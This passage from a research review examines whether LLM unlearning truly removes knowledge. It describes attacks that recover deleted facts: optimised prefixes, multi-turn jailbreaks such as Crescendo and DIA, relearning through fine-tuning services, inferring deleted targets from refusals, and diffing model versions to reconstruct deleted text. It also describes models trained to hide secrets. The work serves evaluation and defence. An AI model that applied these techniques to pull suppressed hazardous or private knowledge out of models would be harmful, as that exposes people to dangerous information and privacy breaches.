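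Guessing remains possible as well. A model that has lost the exact year of Pac-Man's release may still know that arcade games were popular around 1980. If the options are 1962, 1971, 1980 and 1993, it has a good chance of being right. Deeb and Roger limit their formal definition of removal to questions that nobody could practically guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. A fact is fully removed, by this definition, if the weights after unlearning would have been no different had the answer been the other year. In symbols, with Y for the answer and U(θ) for the unlearned weights,

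I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Not every multiple-choice question in the datasets is as hard to guess as that.

The split also does not resolve the objection about answer formats, because both the attack and the test use multiple-choice questions. The reply is therefore strong evidence that these methods left information in the weights, but weaker evidence about how useful that information would be to an attacker.

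If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on some facts might not recover the rest. The gain from an attack is also hard to interpret when the models being compared start from different scores. For this reason, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which uses the same kind of split, relies on accuracy after the attack and compares models that started with nearly equal scores.

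### The same attack on a model that never learned the facts

A control can settle most of these questions for a given set of facts. The evaluator runs the same attack on the unlearned model and on a reference model that never learned the deleted facts, like the one TOFU uses, and scores both with the same test. The difference between the two scores shows how much the attack got from the weights:

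knowledge recovered = score of the unlearned model − score of the model that never learned, both after the attack

If the attack supplies facts or hints, or encourages good guesses, it should also raise the reference model's score, so subtracting that score removes this part of the gain. The subtraction also accounts for repair, because a damaged model that had lost the facts should, once repaired, score about as well as an undamaged model that never had them.

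In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B. They measured extraction strength, which increases with how much of a deleted answer the model can complete word for word. The attacks trained each model on material about either the remaining authors alone or both the remaining and deleted authors. The table gives averages over three forget-set sizes, with general performance before and after training on the remaining authors alone.

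| Model | Before attack | After training on remaining authors | After training on both | General performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned the facts | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 | 0.596 → 0.597 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 | 0.561 → 0.602 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.401 | 0.199 → 0.598 |
| GradDiff | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.441 | 0.498 → 0.602 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 | 0.487 → 0.603 |

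Before the attack, the RMU model looked similar to the control model, which had never learned the facts. Afterwards, the RMU model scored 0.742 and the control model scored 0.071. The attack included material about the deleted authors, but the control model learned almost nothing from it, so nearly all of the RMU model's gain must have come from knowledge it had kept.

The attack on the gradient-ascent model both repaired the model and recovered deleted facts. Training on the remaining authors returned its general performance to normal and raised its extraction strength to 0.284. Repair alone should have left the score near 0.063, the level of the healthy model without the facts. The excess of about 0.22 reflects knowledge that survived deletion.

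These results are consistent with the Phi-1.5 experiment. That model had never seen any of TOFU's authors and had to choose among options, so general patterns could help it a lot. Chen and colleagues' control had already learned the patterns from the remaining authors, and it had to produce exact wording. The result also depends on the model. On Llama-3.2-3B, training on the remaining authors alone raised the RMU model's score only from 0.054 to 0.123, while the control reached 0.071. Most of the smaller model's large gap was gone, but it returned when the attack included the deleted authors.

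Comparison with a model retrained without the deleted data also helps interpret relearning speed, which is hard to judge by itself because a model can learn a new fact quickly too. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO quickly relearned TOFU's deleted authors. The study's own method slowed relearning, but not to the rate of a retrained model. *UNO* (2025) applies the same comparison to image generators. For one collection of faces, every unlearned model regained the deleted feature more readily than a retrained one, but results differed sharply between datasets.

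For facts from a large model's original training, the control would require a second full training run, which Shankar and colleagues call computationally infeasible. Researchers can build the control with little compute when they have taught the model the facts themselves, but the birthday results suggest that such facts may be easier to delete. For hazardous knowledge, evaluators therefore depend mostly on splits like Deeb and Roger's. They can't directly test whether the facts are independent, so they have to argue that they are.

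## How much the weights add when both attackers face the same model

Diamant and colleagues compared one white-box attack with two black-box attacks in 20 settings, and the white-box attack scored higher than both in 17. In one setting it recovered 84% of the accuracy lost to unlearning, while the others recovered nothing. They concluded that models are "relatively safe without full access". But their black-box attacks followed fixed scripts, while the white-box attack used a separate search for each model, so part of the gap is due to greater effort rather than access to the weights.

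### Three attacks in twenty settings

Their test, WMDP++, adds attacks and safe questions on neighbouring topics to WMDP. They applied five unlearning methods to two open models, Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B, for biology and for cybersecurity. The methods were RMU, NPO, SimNPO, ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) and OrthoGrad. ELM trains the model to avoid words that the model associates with an expert on the subject. OrthoGrad removes the part of each forgetting step that conflicts with a small sample of material the model should retain.

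The white-box attack, from Łucki and colleagues, uses gradients to search for a text of at least 100 tokens that brings the unlearned model's hidden states closer to those of the original. The researchers put this text before every test question. There are two black-box attacks. DIA (Dialogue Injection Attack) precedes the question with a short invented conversation in which the model appears to have promised to cooperate. Crescendo approaches the question over four turns about the subject, drawn from a prepared bank.

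The white-box attack did best on the Llama model that had unlearned biology with OrthoGrad. Unlearning had lowered its accuracy from 69.13% to 27.42%, and the attack raised it to 62.45%. The normalised recovery is

(62.45 − 27.42) ÷ (69.13 − 27.42) = 35.03 ÷ 41.71 = 0.84

Both black-box attacks left the same model at 24.74%, slightly below its score without any attack.

The result was the other way round for the Zephyr model that had unlearned biology with ELM. Its accuracy had fallen from 65.91% to 26.63%. The white-box attack raised it to 49.25% and Crescendo to 54.05%:

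white-box: (49.25 − 26.63) ÷ 39.28 = 0.58

Crescendo: (54.05 − 26.63) ÷ 39.28 = 0.70

The table gives the normalised recovery in percent for all 20 settings, first for the white-box attack and then for the better of the two black-box attacks. Negative values appear as zero.

| Method | Llama, biology | Llama, cybersecurity | Zephyr, biology | Zephyr, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 14 / 0 | 5 / 12 |
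| ELM | 44 / 0 | 19 / 0 | 58 / 70 | 45 / 14 |
| NPO | 62 / 0 | 67 / 0 | 65 / 5 | 47 / 35 |
| SimNPO | 79 / 0 | 66 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| OrthoGrad | 84 / 0 | 73 / 31 | 47 / 0 | 57 / 0 |

In 2 of the white-box attack's 17 wins, both with SimNPO on Zephyr, it lowered the model's accuracy, but by less than the scripts did. Two of its three losses were narrow. With RMU in cybersecurity, it lost by 2 questions out of 1,987 on Llama and by 16 on Zephyr. Only the third loss, with ELM, shows a clear black-box lead.

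Someone with the weights can also run the scripts or ask the plain question, so the weights' contribution is the best accuracy by any of these routes minus the best accuracy from questions alone. Across the 20 settings, this difference averages about 10 percentage points and ranges from 0 to 35. It is 16 points in biology and 4 in cybersecurity, where there was less to recover because the original models scored 44% and 42%. The average happens to be close to the 9-point gap in the 2023 test on GPT-J.

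### A tailored search against fixed scripts

The white-box attacker in this test had a lot of help. The search required the original model, which a real attacker normally wouldn't have. Diamant and colleagues also tuned the text on WMDP questions that the original model got right and the unlearned one got wrong, and the final score includes those questions.

The black-box attacks were a poor fit for the task. DIA and Crescendo work by getting past a model's refusals, but WMDP++ takes the highest-scoring letter as the answer even if the model would have refused. Reducing refusals therefore can't raise the score by itself. A long preamble can also disrupt a model that unlearning has already destabilized.

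Diamant and colleagues also tried PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt after each failure. They dropped it because the rewritten prompts gave away answers. A check caught prompts that stated the answer outright, but not those that hinted at it. Dropping PAIR was reasonable, but it left the comparison without any black-box attacker that learns from its failures.

On the Zephyr model unlearned with ELM, a simpler change to the input recovered more than either Crescendo or the white-box attack. When the researchers put ordinary biology questions and their answers before each test question, accuracy rose to 55.8%, a normalised recovery of 74%. Jang and colleagues had added meaningless Hindi text and reached 57.3% accuracy on a Zephyr model unlearned with the same method. ELM's suppression on this model seems to depend heavily on the question appearing alone. The added questions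 and answers didn't help with any of the other four methods.

The white-box rates are probably too low as well. The attack recovered only 14% of the lost accuracy from the Zephyr model unlearned with RMU. Łucki and colleagues had recovered 70% with the same kind of attack on a public RMU version of Zephyr, so the result depends a lot on how well the search goes. Diamant and colleagues also never changed the weights, which is often the most effective way to use them in an attack. Dang and colleagues found that fine-tuning, removing directions and pruning often restored unlearned Zephyr models to near their original accuracy, including models on which the logit lens found nothing at any layer.

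### What a score near 25% can hide

Neither script raised the score in 13 of the 20 settings, and many of the results are suspiciously similar. Biology scores of 24.67% and 24.74%, or 314 and 315 correct answers out of 1,273, recur across four unlearning methods and both models. In cybersecurity, the Llama models unlearned with RMU and SimNPO both scored 26.57% under both scripts.

A likely explanation is that these models gave the same letter every time. A model that always answers "C" is right whenever the answer is C, whatever it knows. Diamant and colleagues don't report which letters the models chose, so this is an inference, but the results on their 100 safe biology questions support it. When shown example questions and answers first, the Llama models unlearned with RMU, NPO, SimNPO and OrthoGrad each scored exactly 25 out of 100 with each of two different sets of examples. A model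 guessing at random would score exactly 25 only about 9% of the time.

A model that keeps answering with the same letter may still hold the knowledge. The Llama model unlearned with OrthoGrad scored 24.74% under both black-box scripts and 62.45% under the white-box attack. The low black-box scores show that the scripts failed on this model, but they are weak evidence about what better questions might recover.

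Near-chance scores can also come from models that tend to avoid answering. Reisizadeh and colleagues added a fifth option to the biology questions, an apology for not knowing the answer, and compared the probabilities of the options' full text. The original model chose the apology 12.4% of the time, an RMU model 62.5% and an NPO model 94.2%. Scoring that allows only A to D makes this avoidance look like guessing.

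Jang and colleagues found something similar when they looked at what an RMU version of Zephyr actually wrote. Only 40% of its replies were a valid letter, and about 40% of those were correct. If the remaining 60% count as guesses, the overall accuracy is

0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25% = 31%

The total therefore looks close to chance, even though the model did much better when it gave a usable answer. RMU may have disturbed those questions least, so the model wouldn't necessarily do as well on the others.

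Guessing can also score well above 25%. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP's biology questions. Options such as "All of the above" are usually correct. A small Gemma model answered 172 questions correctly in every order of the options, and for 39 of them it did so without being given the question.

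An attack that only restored a habit of choosing the longest option could thus raise the OrthoGrad model's score from 27% to 42%, which would count as a 35% recovery even if the model regained no biology knowledge. The white-box attack reached 62%. Measured from a floor of 42%, it still recovered about three quarters of the original model's advantage. The Zephyr models reached only 47% to 52% under their successful white-box attacks, so this habit could explain more of their recovery.

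### Robust or broken

Diamant and colleagues rate RMU as by far the most robust of the five methods. On Llama, much of that robustness seems to come from damage to the model. The version that had unlearned biology fell from 60% to 40% on MMLU and from 100 to 26 correct answers on the safe biology questions. The cybersecurity version scored 23% on MMLU, below chance. A failed attack on a model this damaged is weak evidence that the deleted facts are gone.

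*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024), which introduced ELM, reports similar damage from a separate attempt to apply RMU to Llama-3-8B. The resulting model scored 40.1% on MMLU and 3.9 out of 10 on a test of conversation, yet still answered 49.4% of the hazardous biology questions correctly. Zephyr, for which RMU's designers had published a tuned version, lost only one point on MMLU in WMDP++, but its accuracy on the safe biology questions dropped from 98% to 47%.

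### Whether the optimised text works elsewhere

Anyone can reuse the text from the white-box attack against the same model, so it matters whether that text also works on other models, such as a hosted model whose weights the attacker has never had.

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball and Hasrati, 2025) describes such transfer as well established for text that overcomes refusals. Transfer tends to succeed when the text pushes the hidden states strongly away from the direction that represents refusal. Measured success rates can be modest. In *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025), text optimised on another model succeeded 15.5% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 17% on GPT-4, both now old models.

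Small changes to a model can also stop the transfer. *Snare* (2026) reports that text optimised on three open models worked well on those models but never on versions with a small trained add-on. The add-on appears to be the study's own defence against such text, so an ordinary update might not have the same effect.

These results all concern refusals, but an unlearned model may fail to answer for reasons other than a refusal direction. With RMU, the obstacle is noise in a direction that the developer drew at random, and there is no obvious reason why text that cancels the noise in one model would cancel it in a model unlearned with a different random direction. It is therefore still an open question how often text that recovers deleted knowledge from one model would work on someone else's hosted model.

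### Other tests with both kinds of attack

Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *ST²U*, also report white-box and black-box results side by side, but in different units. Their method corrects the hidden states while the model writes and leaves the weights unchanged. The table compares it on Llama-3.1-8B with RMU and with two other methods that act while the model runs, SCANS and SEGUE. The white-box columns give changes in multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP and MMLU, in percentage points. The black-box columns give the percentage of test prompts for which the model's written output revealed restricted knowledge.

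| Method | White-box: WMDP | White-box: MMLU | No attack | Reworded | Request delayed over several turns | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST²U | +1.2 | −1.9 | 13.8 | 14.6 | 17.6 | 19.3 |
| RMU | +4.9 | −17.3 | 19.8 | 27.6 | 32.4 | 38.0 |
| SEGUE | +8.1 | −3.7 | 32.3 | 39.5 | 45.7 | 48.5 |
| SCANS | +15.8 | +1.3 | 53.1 | 59.2 | 66.5 | 64.9 |

Both kinds of attack rank the four methods in the same order, although subtracting one kind of result from the other would be meaningless. For RMU, the white-box attack produces a small gain and a large loss of general accuracy, so it may have damaged the model before it could recover much.

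The white-box attacker in this test may also disturb the hidden states but not switch the correction off, a restriction no real attacker would follow. Since ST²U doesn't alter the weights, anyone who has them can run the original model without the correction. The 1.2-point gain measures how well the correction withstands interference on a machine that the developer controls. The researchers say they aim to suppress knowledge during use, not to delete it from the weights.

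In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) offer a comparison on TOFU, where the model writes its answers. They trained a small add-on that makes the model uncertain about each word of the deleted answers. They attacked Llama-3.2-1B models with a gradient search that optimised 20 tokens for each question, with the true answer as its target. They call this attack black-box, but computing gradients requires the weights. They also tried two fixed prompts that press the model to answer. The table gives success rates in percent, first for the gradient search and then for the fixed prompts. PDU and BLURNPO are earlier methods designed to limit the damage to other knowledge.

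| Method | 2 authors deleted | 10 authors deleted | 20 authors deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLADE | 0 / 2.5 | 8 / 2.2 | 8 / 2.6 |
| PDU | 4 / 8.7 | 8 / 6.2 | 4 / 2.6 |
| RMU | 16 / 26.3 | 12 / 24.5 | 12 / 10.9 |
| GradDiff | 16 / 30.0 | 28 / 18.8 | 8 / 15.4 |
| NPO | 20 / 22.5 | 32 / 13.0 | 12 / 2.0 |
| BLURNPO | 16 / 40.0 | 36 / 28.2 | 12 / 8.7 |
| SimNPO | 28 / 50.0 | 28 / 54.7 | 16 / 52.6 |

With two deleted authors, the fixed prompts did better against all seven methods. With 10 or 20, the gradient search did better against five of them. Many of these differences mean little because the researchers ran the search on only 25 questions, so each question changes the success rate by 4 percentage points. They counted a reply as a success if its overlap with the true answer was at least 0.5, but a model retrained without the two authors already averaged 0.41 on that measure.

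Still, the gradient search had the weights and the true answer, and against SimNPO it recovered far less than two sentences that anyone could type. An attacker who uses the weights to search for an input won't necessarily find a better one than an attacker who writes it by hand. Changing the weights made more difference. After one pass of fine-tuning on the deleted facts, BLADE's combined score for forgetting and general performance fell by 69%, though some of that drop may come from the fine-tuning reteaching the model the facts.

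### Secrets that models were trained to keep

White-box tools also did worse than black-box ones in a test on knowledge the models certainly had. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use information while denying that they had it. One group of models gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction, and a third tailored its advice to the user's gender. A smaller language model then acted as auditor and tried to guess the secret.

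When the auditor asked directly, the best black-box methods scored about 97 out of 100 on the instruction and 98% on the gender. These methods wrote the start of the model's reply or had the model continue the user's side of the conversation. The best tools for reading hidden states scored 52 out of 100 on the instruction and 87% on the gender. Every method scored below 8% on the secret word.

The researchers suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without recalling the secret, leaving little to find in the hidden states. The tools did much better on ordinary requests, where the model had to use what it knew, raising the auditor's success from 42% to 85% on the secret word and from 52% to 85% on the gender. Someone looking for a deleted fact with the logit lens may likewise miss it if the prompt doesn't make the model retrieve it.

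The comparison has limits. The white-box tools only read hidden states or added noise to them, and none retrained the model. The black-box methods required writing part of the model's reply, which many services don't let users do. The models had also learned to hide facts they were still using, whereas unlearning tries to make a fact unusable.

### How the TOFU and WMDP++ results can both be right

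On TOFU, Gupta and colleagues reported average black-box success rates of 72.8% to 84.3%, which left little room for improvement with access to the weights. In WMDP++, black-box attacks mostly recovered nothing, and access to the weights added as much as 35 points. The two results are compatible because the tests differ in almost everything except the kind of access.

One difference is that TOFU's forget set contains every fact in its test, while WMDP's texts cover its test much less completely. In *SHRED* (2026), only 46.1% of the correct cybersecurity answers shared even one long word with the texts to be forgotten, and the figure of 92.9% for biology included many coincidental matches. Lowering a WMDP score therefore requires changing how the model responds to the whole subject, which also affects reworded questions. On TOFU, blocking particular wordings is enough. This would explain why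 rewording works better on TOFU, though nobody has tested this directly.

The answer format also matters. Each WMDP++ answer is a single letter, either right or wrong. On TOFU, Gupta and colleagues' judge could give credit for a partly correct or even false sentence. Feng and colleagues found that such choices can determine whether an attack looks successful.

The attackers differed most in effort. Diamant and colleagues used the same few scripts for every question, while Gupta and colleagues' attacker revised its prompts for each fact. With the same persistence, Rybak and colleagues raised the success rate on WMDP's biology questions from 25% to 60% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model unlearned with NPO. In WMDP++, the scripts left the success rate for a similar model at about 25%, and the white-box attack raised it to 54%.

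Those figures weaken the conclusion that models are safe from people who can only ask questions. WMDP++ supports that conclusion for people who use ready-made scripts, but it didn't test more persistent attackers. The figures don't show that asking questions can substitute for access to the weights, because Rybak and colleagues' attacker knew the right answers and had thousands of tries at each question, whereas the white-box attack used one piece of text for all the questions.

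## Access between questions and weights

Many attackers fit neither the white-box nor the black-box category. A customer of a fine-tuning service can change a model's weights without being able to read them. Someone who kept an old version of a model can compare it with the new one. Output probabilities alone ranked the right answer first in 14 of the 23 models that Shone and Dunlap tested. An attacker who can only ask questions may want to learn what the developer chose to delete, as well as the deleted answer.

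### Finding the deleted topic from refusals

Suppose a hospital's chatbot has unlearned the connection between one patient and HIV treatment. If it refuses to answer questions about that patient but answers similar questions about every other patient, the refusal reveals the connection. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that exploits this and needs only the unlearned model's written replies.

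The attacker starts with questions that the developer did not delete. Replacing the names in them with blanks produces a list of names and a list of templates, such as "Where was ___ born?". The attack then combines names with templates and scores how much each reply resembles a refusal. A refusal makes the name more suspicious, but a template that draws refusals for many names counts for less. The attack mostly asks about the most suspicious names, but sometimes tries names it has rarely asked about. On TOFU, trying every name in every original template would take 804,138 questions, and the attack used 5,000.

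The researchers tested three unlearning methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using TOFU and two similar datasets. When a model had unlearned a single target, the attack identified it in every run. Random questioning with the same budget found the right author in 19% of the TOFU runs. The attack then put the target's name into all the templates and kept the questions that the model refused. This recovered 86% to 95% of the deleted questions, depending on the dataset, but 32% to 42% of the questions it returned had never been in the forget set. A question counted as recovered if a judge model classified it as having the same topic as a deleted one.

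Identifying the target is the more impressive result, because an attacker who knows the name can automatically recover most of the deleted questions, even from a model that refuses nearly every question about that person.

Standard tests can completely miss this kind of leak, in which unlearning hides an answer but reveals that something was hidden. After unlearning with NPO on one of the datasets, the models' replies shared no words with the deleted answers, yet the attack recovered 96% of the deleted questions.

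The attacker needs a list of candidate names that includes the right one. On TOFU, this list had 223 names. The unlearning method must also produce recognisable refusals. A method that trains the model to give a plausible false answer should leave less of a pattern. With two deleted targets, the attack always ranked both above every other name, but it sometimes misjudged how many targets had been deleted.

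### Changing the weights through a fine-tuning service

Customers who fine-tune a hosted model change its weights but never receive them, so they can't read hidden states, compute gradients or remove a direction. They can still use relearning, which restored most of the accuracy that a downloaded RMU model had lost.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) showed how much text a customer can recover this way. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through the providers' services, and the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 on a separate training platform. The developers had trained the models not to recite books but had not used unlearning to remove any, so the study tests suppression by ordinary safety training.

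The researchers trained each model to expand plot summaries into full passages, using only novels by Haruki Murakami. They then gave it summaries of passages from 51 books by 32 other authors and sampled 100 replies to each. They marked every run of at least five words that matched the book, leaving out phrases that were already in the summary. Coverage is the share of the book's words that they marked.

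Average coverage across the three models was 48.5%. GPT-4o without fine-tuning averaged 7.4% on a larger set of books that included these. The headline figure of 85% to 90% applies to the most extreme cases, such as *Twilight* with GPT-4o (86%) and *Sapiens* with Gemini (85%). *Coraline* reached 92% with GPT-4o. The longest unbroken passage in a single reply was 467 words, up from 26 before fine-tuning.

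Coverage makes the copying look more continuous than it is, because the measure combines 100 replies per passage and counts short matches. On average, 77% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words. Some of these are coincidences, since the fine-tuned models' replies also matched 11.1% of an unrelated book. The figure for *Coraline* is much more reliable, because runs of 50 words or more made up 69% of the book.

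Training on Murakami can't have taught the models the text of *Coraline*. Liu and colleagues also tested what kind of training text the attack needs, using Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, for which the Murakami-trained GPT-4o had reached 72% coverage. Training on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels worked about as well. Training on 5,736 machine-written stories, the same number of examples as in the Murakami set, raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long passages, so learning to expand summaries is not enough for the attack to work.

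Liu and colleagues think training on Woolf's novels works because the novels were almost certainly in the models' original training data, so training on them again reactivates memorised text in general. This is plausible, but the machine-written stories also differ from novels in style, and both controls used a single test book.

The suppression can be traced more directly in Llama-3.1-405B, because its developer published the weights from before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. Coverage reached up to 92% in the earlier version, but only between 10% and 25% in the assistant version. Fine-tuning the assistant version on Murakami brought coverage back up to between 50% and 80%. Nobody has shown that a fine-tuning service would recover as much from a model that had properly unlearned the books.

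A provider also keeps some control over a model's output that it would lose by releasing the weights. For example, Gemini often returned an empty reply because Google's filter had identified the text as a quotation, which lowered some of Gemini's scores.

### What an old version adds to a new one

Someone with the original model can ask it about a deleted fact only if they know what to ask. The original model contains the deleted text along with everything else it learned, and comparing it with the model after deletion helps to identify that text.

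Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Exact Unlearning under Exposure*, found that this works even when the new version has never seen the deleted text. They fine-tuned a model on a collection of texts, then went back to the same starting model and fine-tuned it again without a tenth of the collection. Their attacker knows how each deleted text begins and has the next-token probabilities from both versions. He scores each possible next token v by

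score(v) = log p_old(v) + (w − 1) × [log p_old(v) − log p_new(v)]

With w = 1, this is just the old model. A larger w favours tokens that have become less likely since the deletion. Suppose the old version gives Leonor Vasquim's birthplace as Porto with a probability of 12% and Lisbon with 10%, while the new version gives Porto 12% and Lisbon 2%. With w = 2, the ranking depends on the old probability squared, divided by the new one:

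Lisbon: 0.10² ÷ 0.02 = 0.50

Porto: 0.12² ÷ 0.12 = 0.12

The old version alone would have answered Porto, but the comparison gives Lisbon. The ratio can also be large for nonsense tokens that have almost no probability under either version, so the attack excludes tokens with extremely low probability under the old version.

The table shows the percentage of deleted texts that the attack completed in full. A completion counts if it contains every remaining word in the right order, even with extra words in between. The biology texts are harmless papers that accompany WMDP.

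| Deleted texts | Phi-1.5, old version | Phi-1.5, both versions | Llama-2-7B, old version | Llama-2-7B, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 10.1 | 22.4 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| TOFU authors | 7.0 | 12.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| Biology papers | 6.9 | 19.2 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

The new version alone completed at most 1.3% of the texts, so the retraining had worked by the usual standard. But for an attacker who still had the old version, the deletion raised the recovery rate by 2.5 to 12.3 percentage points. In a simulation with invented medical records, where the attacker knew details such as a patient's name and date of birth, the recovery rate rose from 14% to 21%.

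The attacker doesn't need the weights of the model from before or after the deletion. Wu and colleagues point out that he may have tried to extract the same texts before the deletion and saved the probabilities. These saved probabilities only help with texts he had already targeted.

Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, also found that unlearning can expose the deleted text to someone who compares the model before and after. The comparison can help an attacker confirm that a particular text was in the forget set, or reconstruct it. Their Textual Unlearning Leakage Attack has variants for attackers with and without access to the weights.

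### Reconstructing text from nothing but the difference

*TRACE* (2026) describes an attack that doesn't need even the beginning of the deleted text. It starts with the embedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up a token's row whenever that token appears in the input, so training it to unlearn some text usually changes only the rows for tokens it processes during that training. An attacker with the weights from before and after unlearning can subtract one matrix from the other to list the tokens involved. In some models, the same matrix also produces the output scores, so every row changes a little. The attack on one such model, Qwen2.5-3B, kept the 6,000 tokens whose rows had changed most.

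The attack then builds sentences from the list one token at a time, and scores each partial sentence x by

score(x) = (PPL_new(x) − PPL_old(x)) ÷ PPL_old(x)^A

PPL is perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. A high score means the sentence has low perplexity under the old version of the model and high perplexity under the new one. The exponent A grows with the length of the sentence because even genuine sentences are hard to predict from their first few words. The attack can therefore keep sentences with odd-looking openings at first and become stricter as they get longer.

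When eight texts were deleted at once, the attack reconstructed 90% to 96% of them from Llama-2-7B, across six unlearning methods and two datasets. With the same list of tokens but sentences ranked only by the old version's perplexity, 7.5% to 37.5% were recovered. Deleting more texts at once gives some protection, but the attack still recovered 71% to 74% when 128 were deleted.

The study also ran the attack with only the probabilities from both versions. This is a rare direct comparison, because the model, the deleted texts and the sentence-scoring method stay the same. The study used TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and deleted eight news sentences at a time with NPO. The table shows the percentage of sentences recovered in full.

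| Passes over the text in training | Weights of both versions | Probabilities from both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51.25 | 27.5 |
| 5 | 76.25 | 55.0 |
| 6 | 83.75 | 57.5 |

The weights add 21 to 26 percentage points, all of it from the list of changed tokens. Without that list, the attacker has to consider the entire vocabulary at every step, which for TinyLlama is 32,000 tokens. Eight news sentences might contain 200 different ones. With the main settings, the search keeps at most 120 partial sentences at a time, so the number of possible extensions at each step would be

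with the list: 120 × 200 = 24,000

without it: 120 × 32,000 = 3,840,000

The extra computing is manageable, because running the model once on a partial sentence gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The greater problem is that the true sentence now competes with 160 times as many candidates, and if it ever falls out of the best 120, the search can't return to it. This is most likely in the first few words, when the difference between the two versions is still erratic. A sentence is more likely to stay in the best 120 if the original training made more passes over it.

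These results come from one small model and one unlearning method. The attacker without the weights also had far more access than an ordinary customer, since he could see probabilities for the whole vocabulary from both versions of the model.

In the setting with four passes, *TRACE* recovered only 5% of the sentences after exact retraining, compared with 51% after NPO. Wu and colleagues found the opposite pattern on TOFU with Phi-1.5. Comparing versions raised their recovery rate from 7% to 12% after retraining, but to no more than 9% after any of six approximate methods.

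The results probably differ because the attackers start with different knowledge. An attacker who has the beginning of a text only needs help choosing the next word, and the small but clean difference left by retraining can guide that choice. The approximate methods in that test mostly damaged the model, which blurred the difference. An attacker who starts with nothing must first find the text, and the larger difference left by approximate unlearning is more useful for that.

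Deleting a fact can therefore draw attention to it for as long as an earlier version of the model remains available. An attacker who has never heard of Vasquim has no reason to ask the old version where she was born, but comparing it with the new one can reveal both her name and her birthplace. *TRACE* notes that companies often keep old versions so that they can audit or reverse a change, which gives some of their staff access to both. Anyone who downloaded the old version of an open-weight model can make the comparison as soon as the developer publishes the new one.

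## Keeping a fact from someone who holds the weights

Researchers disagree about whether a developer can stop someone who has the weights from recovering a deleted fact, or can only stop people who query the model. The answer depends largely on when the defence acts. A control that runs alongside the model is useless once the attacker runs the model themselves. Changes made to a trained model withstand some retraining, but the defences that withstand the most act during the model's original training.

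### Controls that run alongside the model

Companies that host models often screen questions and replies with classifiers. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out that such screening, like refusal training, doesn't change the knowledge stored in the model.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, describe a control called ARIA that reads the model's hidden states instead of its text. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. As the model writes, ARIA records how often each feature has been active, its highest value so far, and its highest value in the first 64 tokens. A simple classifier combines these numbers, φ, into a score between 0 and 1:

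g = σ(w · φ + b)

If the score reaches a threshold, the model replies "I don't know". Otherwise its output is exactly what it would have been without ARIA.

On two models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, ARIA lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from about 32% to 0%, and on MMLU by at most 1.4 points. WMDP accuracy stayed at or below 0.25% when the researchers sampled 64 replies per question, reworded the questions or fine-tuned the model. Guessing would give about 25%, so 0% means that ARIA identified practically every question as one to block. The score is a poor measure of how much knowledge ARIA was holding back, which can't have been much, since the original models scored only 7 points above chance.

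A fixed reply also reveals that something is missing. On TOFU, ARIA did worse on Forget Quality than all four weight-changing methods in the comparison, presumably because its replies look nothing like those of a model that never learned about the authors. The attack by Au and colleagues, which uses a model's refusals to find a deleted topic, might work well against ARIA.

As with ST²U, someone with the weights can simply run the model without ARIA.

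### Same outputs, different weights

Changing the weights doesn't necessarily help either. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested a case where unlearning looks perfect from the model's outputs. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English model's output probabilities on both languages until the two almost matched.

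When the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. They also trained a model with random starting weights to copy the English model's outputs, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English model did. The results were similar when they deleted multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract.

The two copies gave nearly the same outputs, so someone who could only question them could hardly have told which one still held traces of Korean. The experiment supports white-box testing more strongly than most published recovery rates do, because it kept the outputs almost constant and varied only the starting weights. It also suggests that a defence must either find the stored knowledge in the old weights or start with new weights.

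### Removing only what is specific to a fact

Sondej and Yang tried to find it in the old weights. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), they argue that attackers can undo unlearning because most of the change falls on things that many facts share. A training step changes a weight matrix by roughly

ΔW ∝ g aᵀ

where a is the list of numbers entering the matrix and g is the gradient at its output, the direction in which that output should change. For a sentence about the capital of France, much of a and g would be the same for any other capital. In one example, the update for unlearning that Paris is the capital of France acted 84% as strongly on the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain. An attacker who later trains the model on other capitals would repair the shared part, and Paris would come back too.

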